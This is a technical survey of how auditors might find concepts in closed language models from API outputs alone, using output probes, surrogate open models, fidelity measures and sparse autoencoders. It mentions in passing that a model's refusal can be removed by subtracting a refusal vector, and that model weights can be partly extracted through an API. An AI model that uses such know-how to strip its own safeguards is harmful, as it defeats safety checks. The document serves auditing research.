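None of this identifies a concept. W is the same for every prompt, so it can't show what the model represented while answering a particular one. An auditor needs z, or something equivalent, for each prompt.

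### Turning a last-layer probe into an output probe

The pair y from the toy model is such an equivalent. Suppose the best linear probe for some concept is a + 2b, which scores prompts A, B and C at 4, 7 and 1. The auditor can't see a or b, only y₁ = b − a and y₂ = b. But b equals y₂ and a equals y₂ − y₁, so the probe's score is

a + 2b = (y₂ − y₁) + 2y₂ = 3y₂ − y₁

For the three prompts this again gives 4, 7 and 1. The auditor doesn't have to know how to convert y into z, because training a linear probe on labelled values of y finds the weights −1 and 3, just as training one on z would find 1 and 2.

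The same holds for real models. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, proved that if z has D numbers, comparing D tokens with one reference token gives a vector y = Az, where A is a fixed table of D by D numbers. If A is invertible, every linear probe w on z has an exact counterpart on y:

w · z = (A⁻ᵀw) · y

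where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A with its rows and columns swapped. The unknown change of coordinates that prevents an outsider from recovering W exactly makes no difference here, because the probe's weights absorb it. An unlucky choice of tokens could make A non-invertible and lose information, but Nazir and colleagues found this easy to avoid.

For Llama 3.1-8B, the auditor would need log-probabilities for the same 4,097 tokens on every prompt, rather than for the whole vocabulary of 128,000.

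Other ways of finding concepts don't carry over as well. Difference-of-means scores depend on the coordinates, so two texts can rank in one order on z and the opposite order on y. Clustering and the recursive feature machines that Beaglehole and colleagues used also depend on the coordinates, because both measure distances between embeddings. An auditor who had narrowed the unknown transformation down to a rotation could use all of these methods, because rotations preserve lengths and angles.

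Even a linear probe may perform slightly differently on y, because most training procedures penalise large weights, and a probe that needs only small weights on z may need large ones on y. The equivalence applies to the embedding after the normalising step, so a concept that affected only the length of the vector before that step would leave little or no trace in the outputs.

The same algebra shows that steering after the last layer can only add a fixed bias to each token's logit. Adding εc to z changes the logits from Wz to Wz + εWc. In the toy model, c = (0, 1) and ε = 1 raise "no" and "maybe" by 1, lower "never" by 1 and leave "yes" unchanged, whatever the prompt. At earlier layers, the effect of the added vector can depend on the context, because later layers process it together with the model's other activations.

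### Short lists and sampling

Commercial APIs that return log-probabilities list at most 20 tokens. Twenty log-probabilities give 19 differences, far too few to determine the 4,096 numbers of an embedding like Llama's. The listed tokens also change from prompt to prompt, so the differences measure z along different directions each time, and an auditor can't use them as inputs to a single probe. The exception is a task where the same few tokens always appear, such as a yes-or-no question, which gives the auditor a log-odds that measures z along one fixed direction.

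Estimating the missing values doesn't solve the problem, because using a probe requires knowing which token each value belongs to. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) reports that the logits of four models fall along a nearly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rank. With the top logits and the slope of that line, one can approximate the probability of the 1,000th most likely token, but not identify the token.

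Even a short list of log-probabilities can reveal which number format a model uses for its logits. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues identified the format from a single API call. They found that GPT-4 used 32-bit numbers, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format called BF16. In BF16, a logit between 16 and 32 has to be a multiple of 0.125, so even a complete list of log-probabilities from such a model would give only a rounded version of z.

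If the provider returns no log-probabilities, the auditor has to estimate probabilities by repeating the same prompt. With N requests, the estimate for a token with probability p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing by p gives the relative error:

relative error = √((1 − p) / (pN))

Estimating a token's probability p with a relative error of 10% takes N = 100(1 − p)/p requests. That is 9,900 requests for a token with a probability of 0.01 and about a million for one with a probability of 0.0001.

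An output probe for a model of Llama's size needs the probabilities of 4,097 tokens. These add up to at most 1, so at least one is 1/4,097 or less, and estimating it this accurately takes at least 409,600 requests per prompt. A training set of 400 prompts would therefore take at least 164 million requests. This minimum assumes that all the tokens are equally likely. Real probabilities are much more uneven, so the true figure would be far higher. On recent Claude models, some tokens would never appear.

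Sampling is more practical when an auditor needs one average instead of thousands of separate values. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) averages the log-probabilities of a text's tokens under a given model to test whether that model wrote the text. In most settings, the test worked nearly as well with 1,000 samples as with exact probabilities.

### Why middle layers stay out of reach

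Even with a complete list of log-probabilities, an auditor could probe only the last layer, and interpretability researchers expect to find many concepts in earlier layers. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) includes instructions for a language model that names the features of sparse autoencoders. The instructions associate shallow layers with words and formatting, middle layers with reasoning, style and intent, and deep layers with output-related features such as answer formats and refusal. This is a rule of thumb, which the model should override when the evidence suggests otherwise.

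A concept can be present at a middle layer and leave no clear trace in the output. Researchers who have a model's weights can multiply a middle-layer embedding by W to see which tokens it favours, a technique called the logit lens. According to *PatchLens* (2026), later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and information that the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) has a separate category for concepts that are present in the embeddings but not aligned with the output, and difference-of-means steering fails for these concepts.

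The rank argument doesn't extend to these layers because it depends on the step from z to the logits being linear, which means that if one embedding is the sum of two others, its logits are the sum of theirs. The steps between earlier layers include functions that don't preserve sums. According to the blog post by Carlini and colleagues, even one such function would stop the method from recovering a second layer.

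Khilar argues that the obstacle is missing information in the outputs rather than the lack of a clever technique. In one test, the 64-number embeddings entering a nonlinear layer of a toy model varied along only eight directions. Khilar could change that layer's first weight matrix, which had 2,048 entries, in 1,792 independent ways (87.5% of the total) without affecting any output, because the changes involved only directions that the embeddings never took. A toy model can't establish how much is unrecoverable in a large transformer, and Khilar leaves a proof for realistic models open.

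Concept extraction depends more on the embeddings than on the weights, but the embeddings can't always be recovered from the outputs either. Suppose two prompts produce the middle-layer embeddings (2, 1, 5) and (2, 1, −3), and a later layer erases the third number. The outputs are then identical, so no analysis of them can recover the difference. Real models may not erase anything so completely, but rounding can easily remove a small difference that remains.

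The last layer is enough to detect some concepts, such as ambition in the tests by Abdelwahab and colleagues, but an auditor could have found ambition by reading the texts. The outputs are least likely to help with concepts that a model represents while processing a prompt but doesn't use to choose its next word.

### The extended logit matrix

A concept that has no effect on the next token may still affect the model's response to a later question. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) studies a larger table of outputs, called the extended logit matrix, that would record such delayed effects.

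Each row of the table represents a history, a text such as "The patient told the doctor that". Each column combines a future, such as "she had stopped taking her", with a possible next token, such as "pills". To fill in an entry, the researchers append the future to the history and record the token's log-probability minus the average log-probability across the vocabulary. A row therefore describes how the model would continue after many different extensions of the same history.

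If the only future is an empty one, this is the ordinary table of logits, and its rank can't exceed the hidden size. With more futures, that limit is no longer guaranteed. For example, if a model's final embedding is a single number, each combination of history and future has its own number, and the last layer doesn't require those numbers to be related. If the extended table still has a low rank, the cause must be some regularity in the model or in language.

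Golowich and colleagues took about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from Wikipedia and tested several open models, including OLMo-7b. The full table would have had about ten trillion entries, so they kept only the 50 most likely tokens for each future. They then measured how quickly the singular values shrink and found that the i-th value was roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α = 0.536 for OLMo-7b.

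If α is above the critical value of 1/2, a fixed number of dimensions is enough to approximate the table to a given accuracy, however large the table becomes, but below 1/2 the number of dimensions has to grow in proportion to the table. An untrained version of the smaller OLMo-1b had an exponent of 0.374, so the structure comes from training, and it appeared early in that process.

The result for OLMo-7b is only just above the threshold. By the researchers' formula, the error is proportional to the number of dimensions raised to the power 1/2 − α, which is −0.036 here. If this held for an unlimited table, halving the error would take about 200 million times as many dimensions. The researchers also found that α tended to fall slightly as they added histories and futures, although they expect the pattern to hold for larger tables. Their other measure, the gap between the approximation's next-token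 probabilities and the real ones, is more encouraging. It narrowed steadily between 5 and 500 dimensions, at a similar rate for small and large tables.

The rows also appear to reflect what the texts are about. For each history, the researchers found the other history with the most similar row. A passage about an airfield in Nigeria matched one about a Canadian air base that had become a municipal airport. Not every match makes sense. A passage about deregulating airlines matched one about Green parties.

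In a further experiment on OLMo-1b, the researchers expressed the row of a new text as a weighted sum of other texts' rows. They then generated a continuation of the new text by applying the same weights to the model's logits after the other texts. The continuations were mostly coherent and used details from the new text. When the researchers calculated the weights from next-token logits alone, the continuations usually made sense for only the first few words. The extended rows therefore contain information about a text that its next-token probabilities lack.

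Auditors might therefore be able to find concepts without internal access, since each text gets a vector that depends only on outputs. The researchers left this open, asking "can we extract concepts and features in this representation space?" A follow-up, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), instead aims to learn a close copy of a model from approximate logits.

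To try it on a commercial model, an auditor would again need log-probabilities for tokens they choose. The table for OLMo-7b covers about 100 million combinations of history and future, with 50 log-probabilities for each. A study of one concept could use a much smaller table, but an API that returns log-probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens would leave gaps in it. If the API returned no log-probabilities, the auditor would have to estimate every entry by sampling.

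## Using an open model to explain a closed one

An auditor who cannot see a closed model's hidden embeddings can use an open model as a surrogate, extracting concepts from it and arguing that they also hold for the closed one. For example, the auditor might find a refusal vector in Llama 3.1-8B, show that subtracting it makes the model answer harmful requests, and conclude that GPT-4o refuses in the same way.

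In auditing, "surrogate" can also mean a small model that imitates a closed model's outputs and is not examined for concepts. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) fits such surrogates to the scores a closed model returns, to estimate how differently that model treats two demographic groups. Among the surrogates that match the scores so far, the method finds the ones with the largest and smallest gap between the groups, then queries the closed model on the texts where those two surrogates' scores differ most. With GPT-4.1-mini scoring biographies, this took 340 queries on average to estimate the gap to within 0.02, compared with 1,748 for ordinary stratified sampling.

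### Do models converge?

The main reason to hope that concepts carry over is that capable models may come to represent the world in similar ways. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. Their evidence includes the finding that as vision models and language models get larger, their representations increasingly match in which items are close together and which are far apart.

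*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) later narrowed this claim by showing that common similarity scores rise with model size even when the embeddings are unrelated. One cause is that longer embeddings produce more chance similarity when the number of examples stays the same. Another is that researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which for two 32-layer models is the best of 1,024.

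To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the examples so that embeddings no longer matched, recomputed the score many times, and counted only the similarity above the shuffled scores. Most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared. The models' neighbours, the examples closest to a given example, still overlapped more than chance would produce. With 1,000 examples, two unrelated models would share about 1% of each example's ten nearest neighbours by chance.

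*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. When all the examples were linked into the shortest possible network, models increasingly shared the same links, but the agreement weakened when the lengths of the links also had to match. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes the conflicting conclusions in this debate to the criteria, since neighbours, networks and distances set different standards for alignment.

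Shared neighbours are not enough to transfer a concept vector from one model to another. A difference-of-means vector is a direction in embedding space, and two models can agree on every example's neighbours even if no linear map turns one model's embeddings into the other's.

### What a concept vector needs in order to carry over

Suppose two models agree completely, so that a fixed matrix A turns the surrogate's embedding of any text into the target's. A difference-of-means vector v in the surrogate then corresponds to Av in the target, but the auditor still has to know A to compute Av.

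The "fear of marriage" example shows why. Its concept vector was (3, −1, 0), and the two prompts with the concept scored 8 and 14, while the two without it scored 2 and 0. A closed model might store the same three numbers for each prompt, but with the first two swapped. If the auditor applies (3, −1, 0) to those embeddings, the prompts with the concept score 0 and −2, lower than the 2 and 8 for those without it. The right vector for the closed model is (−1, 3, 0), but the auditor cannot work that out from the surrogate.

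In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) tested whether probes transfer between Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and embeddings of the same length. Probes trained on one model performed at chance level on the other.

An auditor with only API access can carry over a claim from the open model to the closed one, such as "it has a direction for this concept and uses it in this way", but not the vector itself. Carrying over a claim about use requires a map between the two models' embeddings, and it also requires the models to turn corresponding embeddings into corresponding answers. The auditor can partly test the second requirement from outputs.

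### Four kinds of fidelity

*Surrogate Fidelity*, the paper by Chlenski and colleagues, proposes such tests. They start from the log-odds of two answers, which depend only on the last-layer embedding z and the two answers' output vectors:

log-odds = z · (u(yes) − u(no)) = z · v

The log-odds are therefore the projection of z onto a single direction v, multiplied by the length of v. If the target's embeddings are a linear function of the surrogate's, and the target's v corresponds to the surrogate's v under the same map, the two models' log-odds must be proportional. A weak correlation between them rules out a close match of this kind, but a strong one doesn't prove a match because the log-odds depend on only one direction out of thousands.

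Suppose the open model is given the passage "The museum is closed on Mondays. Staff use that day to clean the galleries" and asked whether visitors can enter on a Monday. Its embeddings have two numbers, with u(yes) = (1, 0) and u(no) = (0, 1), so their difference is v = (1, −1). The embedding of the full prompt is (1, 4), which gives log-odds of −3, so "no" is about 20 times as likely as "yes".

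The auditor then deletes the first sentence, which changes the embedding to (2, 2) and the log-odds to 0. The sentence's attribution is the old log-odds minus the new, or −3. Subtracting the new embedding from the old gives (−1, 2), and the dot product of this difference with v is also −3.

The auditor sees only log-probabilities for the closed model. Suppose its log-odds are −5 with the sentence and −4 without it, an attribution of −1. Both models answer "no", but the sentence accounts for all of the open model's log-odds and only a fifth of the closed model's. The closed model may have relied on the sentence about cleaning.

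Chlenski and colleagues repeat this over thousands of prompts and define four kinds of fidelity:

- Prediction fidelity is the agreement between the two models' log-odds.
- Attribution fidelity is the agreement between their attributions.
- Mechanistic fidelity is the agreement between their internal responses to the same deletion. These include how far the embedding moves, how closely the movement aligns with v, and how much attention the model pays to the deleted text.
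- Cross-level fidelity is how well the surrogate's internal responses predict the target's attributions.

For two-way questions, they measure each as r², the squared correlation, which is 1 if one set of numbers is an exact linear function of the other and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Mechanistic fidelity requires access to the internals of both models, so nobody can measure it for an API-only target. The other three require only log-probabilities from the target.

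A deletion can move the embedding far without moving it in a direction that changes the log-odds. In the example, a deletion that changed the embedding by (3, 3) would move it almost twice as far as deleting the museum sentence did but leave the log-odds unchanged.

### Results on eleven models

The study covers four Llama models, four sizes of Qwen 2.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The main benchmark, BoolQ, has 3,270 passages, each with a true-or-false question. Chlenski and colleagues deleted every sentence in turn, including those in the instructions and the question, for a total of 27,516 deletions. They also tested 10,000 deletions of single words.

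The table gives median r² on BoolQ. The prediction and attribution figures cover all 55 pairs of models, and the mechanistic figures cover the ten pairs among five open models. For cross-level fidelity, those five predict the attributions of all the others.

| Fidelity | What is compared | Sentences deleted | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Log-odds | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| Attribution | Changes in log-odds | 0.451 | 0.168 |
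| Mechanistic | Average attention | 0.904 | 0.801 |
| Mechanistic | Distance the embedding moves | 0.843 | 0.538 |
| Mechanistic | Alignment of the movement with v | 0.201 | 0.019 |
| Cross-level | Surrogate's attention and target's attributions | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Cross-level | Surrogate's alignment and target's attributions | 0.257 | 0.035 |

For pairs of one open and one closed model, median fidelity was 0.669 for prediction and 0.404 for attribution. The other benchmarks were ANLI (whether one text follows from another), WinoGrande (filling a blank with one of two options) and RACE (four-option exam questions). Prediction fidelity was higher than attribution fidelity in 360 of 385 comparisons across all tests. On WinoGrande both were low, at 0.224 for prediction and 0.152 for attribution.

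Random variation explains little of the gap. Five more runs of each model showed that even the two noisiest, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, could in principle have reached an attribution fidelity of 0.913 with each other.

The attention results suggest that models with similar internals may not have similar reasons for their answers. The open models attended to the same sentences, but their attention gave almost no information about which way a sentence would move another model's answer. This is partly because an attribution can be negative and attention can't. Average attention scored 0.199 when compared with only the size of the attribution, ignoring its sign.

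Another internal measurement, how far the surrogate's embedding moved when a sentence was deleted, did better. For sentences in the passage, it predicted the size of another model's attribution with an r² of 0.425. Across all sentences, r² was only 0.108, because deleting an instruction moves the embedding a lot but hardly changes the answer. An open model's internals can therefore help show how much a piece of evidence matters to another model, though this measure doesn't show which answer the evidence favours.

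Agreement was even lower when the researchers changed the instructions instead of deleting text. They tried ten alternative system prompts on the hardest part of ANLI. The models' predictions became more alike, with the average r² rising from 0.385 to 0.480, but the r² for the changes in their log-odds was only 0.092.

### Holding the correct answer fixed

The gap between prediction and attribution fidelity comes partly from how the researchers pooled the questions. Suppose two models both give log-odds averaging around 10 when the correct answer is "true" and around −10 when it is "false". Within each group, each model's log-odds vary with a standard deviation of 3, independently of the other model's. With equal numbers of each answer, r² across all the questions is still 0.84, only because both models usually get the answer right.

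Chlenski and colleagues therefore recalculated both measures within groups of BoolQ questions that share a correct answer.

| Questions | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

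Within a group, the gap nearly closes or disappears. When both models are right, their sentence attributions match more closely than their confidence levels do. This weakens the paper's main finding that models often give the same answers for different reasons. The surrogates are still not good, since an r² of about 0.5 leaves about half of the variation in the other model's attributions unexplained.

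Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a surrogate. Ranking the 55 pairs by prediction fidelity gives almost the same order as ranking them by attribution fidelity, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

### When Qwen explains GPT-4o

An open model explains a closed one well on some questions, though averages over all questions don't show this. Chlenski and colleagues measured how often the same passage sentence had the largest effect on both Qwen 2.5-14B and GPT-4o. They ranked the questions by support, which is how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence.

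Qwen identified the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o 82% of the time on the third of questions with the highest support. Picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question was right 63% of the time, and picking at random would have been right 29% of the time. On the other two-thirds, Qwen was right 47% of the time.

The auditor can calculate support from the open model alone, so they can tell in advance which explanations are more likely to hold. Across the six models the researchers ran through an API, Qwen's rate was 76–86% on high-support questions and 43–53% on the rest. Pairs of these models agreed with each other about as often, with a median of 78% on the same high-support questions. Ranking questions by the surrogate's confidence instead did not raise the rate for any target.

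The method works best on questions where an explanation is least needed. Qwen answered "true" to more than four-fifths of the high-support questions. In BoolQ, a true answer is usually stated in one sentence of the passage, whereas a false answer often depends on what the passage leaves out, which deleting text cannot reveal. On high-support questions that Qwen answered "false", the match was only 53–68%.

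Errors are a greater problem for an auditor, because a surrogate gives little help with mistakes that only the closed model makes. When a closed model was wrong and Qwen gave the same wrong answer, the two models shared a top sentence on 66–80% of high-support questions. When the closed model was wrong and Qwen was right, the rate fell to 40–49%, no better than on low-support questions.

The study is also limited to classification, and it uses the probabilities of the reply's first token, so it doesn't address answers that follow long reasoning. All eleven models date from 2024 or 2025. The APIs also omitted "true" or "false" from the list of likely tokens when a model was nearly certain, so the researchers had to leave out the cases where closed models were most confident.

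An auditor can't easily repeat the test on a model that returns no log-probabilities, because estimating them by sampling could work only for questions on which the model is unsure. GPT-4.1's log-odds on BoolQ sometimes exceed 30 in absolute value. At log-odds of 30, the less likely answer would turn up about once in ten trillion samples.

### Moving concept vectors between models

Chlenski and colleagues did not test concept vectors or SAE features, but suggest both for future work. Other researchers have transferred them between open models and found that many concepts in one model have counterparts in another, but every method requires the target model's hidden embeddings or weights.

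The most common approach is to estimate the matrix A by running the same texts through both models, recording the hidden embeddings, and finding the linear map that best predicts one set from the other. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) does this for models of different sizes within the same family. After mapping, probes trained on a small Pythia model were about as accurate on a larger one's embeddings as probes trained on the larger model itself. Steering was less reliable. Vectors from Gemma-2 2B made the 9B version reply in some languages as well as its own vectors did, but worked poorly for others. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) uses the same kind of map to steer a large model with a small model's vectors, and also needs embeddings from both.

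Attempts to transfer concept directions between model families have had mixed results. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) reports that directions translated from Gemma into Llama steered less effectively than vectors computed in Llama itself. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a direction for step-by-step reasoning worked about as well between families as within one. Its effect was comparable to asking the target to reason step by step, which an API customer can do without any vector. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) finds that directions for personality-like traits carry over between two variants of OLMo-3-7B, in contrast to its results across families. All three procedures require write access to the target.

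Some features exist in only one model, so they cannot be translated to another. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses a dictionary of features learned from the embeddings of two models at once. To translate a steering vector, the researchers find the shared features most similar to it in one model and take a weighted average of the same features' vectors in the other. They leave out features that only one model has. An auditor who studied only the surrogate would never find a concept that exists only in the closed model.

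One method avoids hidden embeddings but needs part of the weights. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits the map between two models on their output vectors u(t), then uses it to steer Llama 3 8B with vectors from the 1B and 3B versions. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) describes fitting such a map on 100,000 tokens. Carlini and colleagues recovered these output vectors through an API, but only up to an unknown change of coordinates, and providers have since restricted the method they used. Even with these vectors, steering would require write access to the model.

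If the target descends from the surrogate, a map between them may be unnecessary. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four open base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: a chat model, and a reasoning model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by no more than 0.027 on the main benchmark.

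The case for using an open model as a surrogate is strongest when a company sells a fine-tuned version of that model through an API, because an auditor then has good reason to expect that concepts found in the open model are still there. The auditor still couldn't run the probe on the company's model. Even with access, the auditor would need to use the probe carefully, since the probes Tsatsos tested flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

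Bakker and Louizos move probes between unrelated models without fitting a map, by describing each text by its angles to a fixed set of a few hundred anchor texts, measured separately inside each model. For example, if a text has the embedding (1, 0) in one model and two anchors have (1, 1) and (0, 1), the angles are 45 and 90 degrees. If the embeddings in another model are rotated by a quarter turn, the text becomes (0, 1) and the anchors (−1, 1) and (−1, 0), but the angles are the same. A probe trained on the angles in one model can therefore work in the other, even if their embeddings have different numbers of dimensions.

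In tests on trivia, unsafe replies and mathematics, the transferred probes kept on average at least 85% of the original probes' performance above chance. This is better evidence for shared concepts than a similarity score, because the same decision rule worked in models that different companies had trained separately. The method needs no labels from the target, but it needs the target's hidden embeddings for the anchors and for every text to be checked.

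A probe transferred from other models can also fail without warning. When the researchers applied a probe for correct mathematical solutions to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, its AUROC was 52.4%, close to chance. A probe trained directly on GPT-OSS reached about 78.5%, so the model did represent the property, but in a way that the transferred probe couldn't detect. Discovering this required both hidden embeddings and labelled examples from GPT-OSS, so an auditor who had studied only the other models would not have known that the probe had failed.

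## Describing a closed model's text with an open model's concepts

An auditor can also use an open model to describe what a closed model writes. The auditor collects the closed model's completions, feeds them to the open model and extracts concepts from its hidden embeddings. In this role the open model is a reader model, not a surrogate, so its internals don't have to resemble the closed model's. The findings describe the text using the reader model's concepts, and they don't support claims about how the closed model works.

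Because the method needs only completions, it works on Claude and other models that return no log-probabilities. It also works on saved replies from models that a provider has since withdrawn.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used Llama 3.3 70B as the reader. They found concepts in its hidden embeddings with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that Goodfire had trained on that model.

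### From hidden embeddings to named features

An SAE is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns the hidden embedding x of one token into a longer list of feature activations a, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from that list:

a = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Da + c

E and D are tables of weights, b and c are fixed offsets, and σ in its simplest form replaces negative numbers with zero. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* gives the quantity that training minimises, for an earlier SAE on a smaller Llama model:

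loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + β‖a‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the embedding and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the activations times a constant β. This penalty pushes most activations to zero, so the SAE has to reconstruct each embedding from a few features. Each column of D is one feature's direction in the space of hidden embeddings.

For example, an SAE could have three features for embeddings of two numbers, with both offsets at zero:

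| Feature | Row of E | Column of D |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a question | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Apologises | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Contains code | (−½, −½) | (−1, −1) |

The embedding (−2, −2) gives −2, −2 and 2. After σ removes the negative numbers, only "contains code" is active, at 2, and the decoder rebuilds (−2, −2) exactly. The SAE can distinguish three concepts in two dimensions as long as they rarely occur together. If a token combines a question at strength 3 with code at strength 2, its embedding is (3, 0) + (−2, −2) = (1, −2). The encoder then gives 1, 0 and 0.5, and the decoder rebuilds (0.5, −0.5) instead of (1, −2). Real SAEs make errors too, and McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024) write in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* that theirs capture only a fraction of the model's computation.

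The SAE that Jiang and colleagues used takes its input from layer 50 of Llama's 80 layers and has 65,536 features. On average, 121 of them are active on a token, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. The SAE's training text came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots.

Training produces numbered features without names. A language model names a feature by comparing ten phrases that activate it with ten that don't, then describing what sets the first group apart. Jiang and colleagues found existing labels for 61,521 features and wrote new labels where a result depended on them.

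A 300-token reply produces 300 lists of activations. The researchers keep each feature's highest activation across the tokens, so the reply becomes one list of 65,536 numbers. If the "apologises" feature has activations of 0, 0, 2.1 and 0.4 on four tokens, its value for the text is 2.1. An average would dilute a property that appears in only one phrase.

To count how common a feature is, they reduce this value to whether the feature was active anywhere in the reply. This inflates the counts for long replies. A feature that activates by chance on one token in a thousand will appear in about 10% of 100-token replies and 39% of 500-token replies, so a wordier model can seem to express almost every concept more often.

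### SAEs on an embedding endpoint

An SAE can break down any collection of vectors, including those from an embedding endpoint. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the vectors that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small produced for about 425,000 astrophysics and computer science abstracts. GPT-4o named the features, and GPT-4o-mini used each name to predict which other abstracts would activate the feature. The median correlation between GPT-4o-mini's confidence and the actual activations was 0.85–0.98 for astrophysics and 0.65–0.71 for computer science, depending on the SAE.

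These features describe the endpoint's model and the abstracts. They would not reveal a chat model's concepts even if that model had written the abstracts.

The endpoint's single vector per text also tends to reflect the subject more than how the text is written. When Jiang and colleagues searched chatbot replies for "model stuck in repetitive loop", a larger OpenAI embedding model returned a passage about a corrupted context memory, while the SAE features returned a text that kept repeating the same French words. Auditors usually want to find actual malfunctions, like the one in the second text, rather than descriptions of them.

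### Comparing sets of replies

Suppose an auditor sends the same 1,000 prompts to three models and wants to know what is distinctive about the first. The reader processes all 3,000 replies, and the auditor counts how many replies from each model activate each feature. With invented counts, the result might be:

| Feature | Target model | Model B | Model C | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what the user meant | 310 | 120 | 190 | +12 points |
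| Uses tables | 420 | 80 | 410 | +1 point |
| Apologises | 50 | 60 | 140 | −9 points |

The difference is the target's frequency minus the highest frequency among the other models. For the first feature, that is 31% − 19% = 12 percentage points. Subtracting the others' average instead would give tables a difference of 17.5 points, even though model C uses tables almost as often as the target.

Jiang and colleagues relabel up to 200 features with the largest differences, using examples from the replies. Many of these features overlap, so a language model merges them into at most ten hypotheses, such as "this response asks for more context".

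A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then checks each hypothesis against one reply at a time, without being told which model wrote the reply. It explains its reasoning and answers yes or no, and it is instructed to answer no if unsure. The researchers count the yes answers for each model and accept the hypothesis if the frequencies differ by more than one point. In the example, the judge might find a question about what the user meant in 280 of the target's replies and 230 of model C's, so the reported difference would be 5 points, not 12.

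A misleading feature label can lead to a useless hypothesis, but it shouldn't produce a false finding by itself, because the final figures come from the judge. But the one-point threshold is low. For a behaviour in about 20% of replies, the standard error of the difference between two independent sets of 1,000 is 1.8 points, so a 2-point gap could be noise, though a 20-point gap is far too large to be.

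### Tests against known differences

Jiang and colleagues first tested whether the method could recover differences they already knew. One test compared descriptions of films in one genre with those of other films, and the other compared ordinary chatbot replies with replies in a particular tone, such as casual or sarcastic. GPT-5 scored the labels of the top five features against the true genre or tone, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for neither. The average score was 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones.

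GPT-5 did about as well without the SAE. When the researchers gave it both sets of texts and asked it to state the main difference in one sentence, it scored 0.90 on genres and 0.78 on tones.

Some of the SAE's lower marks may be too harsh. For the "organized" tone, the top feature was about transitions between questions and answers in educational content, which counted as only related. But the instruction for that tone told the model to write its replies as a list of frequently asked questions, so the feature's label described the text more precisely than "organized" did. Other top features did not match at all, such as the one for musicals, which was about developing a creative scenario.

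### Grok-4 and five generations of OpenAI models

The researchers then sent 1,000 chat prompts to ten models to find out what was distinctive about some of them. Their best-known result is that Grok-4, from xAI, clarifies ambiguities more often than the nine others, which included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Claude models. It led the runner-up by 20 points. One riddle described eggs in a carton and then asked how many had left the basket. Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle had not mentioned a basket earlier, answered for each possible reading and invited the user to clarify.

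The size of this lead depends on how one defines the behaviour. The paper's full list of verified hypotheses has no entry called "clarifies ambiguities", but Grok-4 led by 45.6 points on asking for more context, by 20.4 on disclaimers about reliability or subjectivity, and by 19.3 on admitting that it might have misunderstood. To track the behaviour in later versions, an auditor would have to settle on one definition.

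The researchers also tried a method without an SAE, in which a language model lists the differences between replies to the same prompt and then groups them. The result for Grok-4 was similar, with a lead of 17.8 points on a playful, conversational style that acknowledges ambiguity. Only the SAE method flagged corrupted characters in the replies of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, with a lead of 35.4 points. An auditor would need to check whether the model produced them or they appeared when the replies were saved.

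To study change over time, Jiang and colleagues compared GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. They looked for features that became more common with every release, ranked them by total increase and checked the top ones with the judge. Later models gave more nuanced explanations that acknowledged trade-offs, and used more list-like layouts and hyphenated technical terms. Starting with GPT-4.1, they also offered personalised follow-ups.

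The ranking and the judge are essential. A feature whose frequency varied at random would still rise at all four steps one time in 120, which would produce about 550 false trends among 65,536 features.

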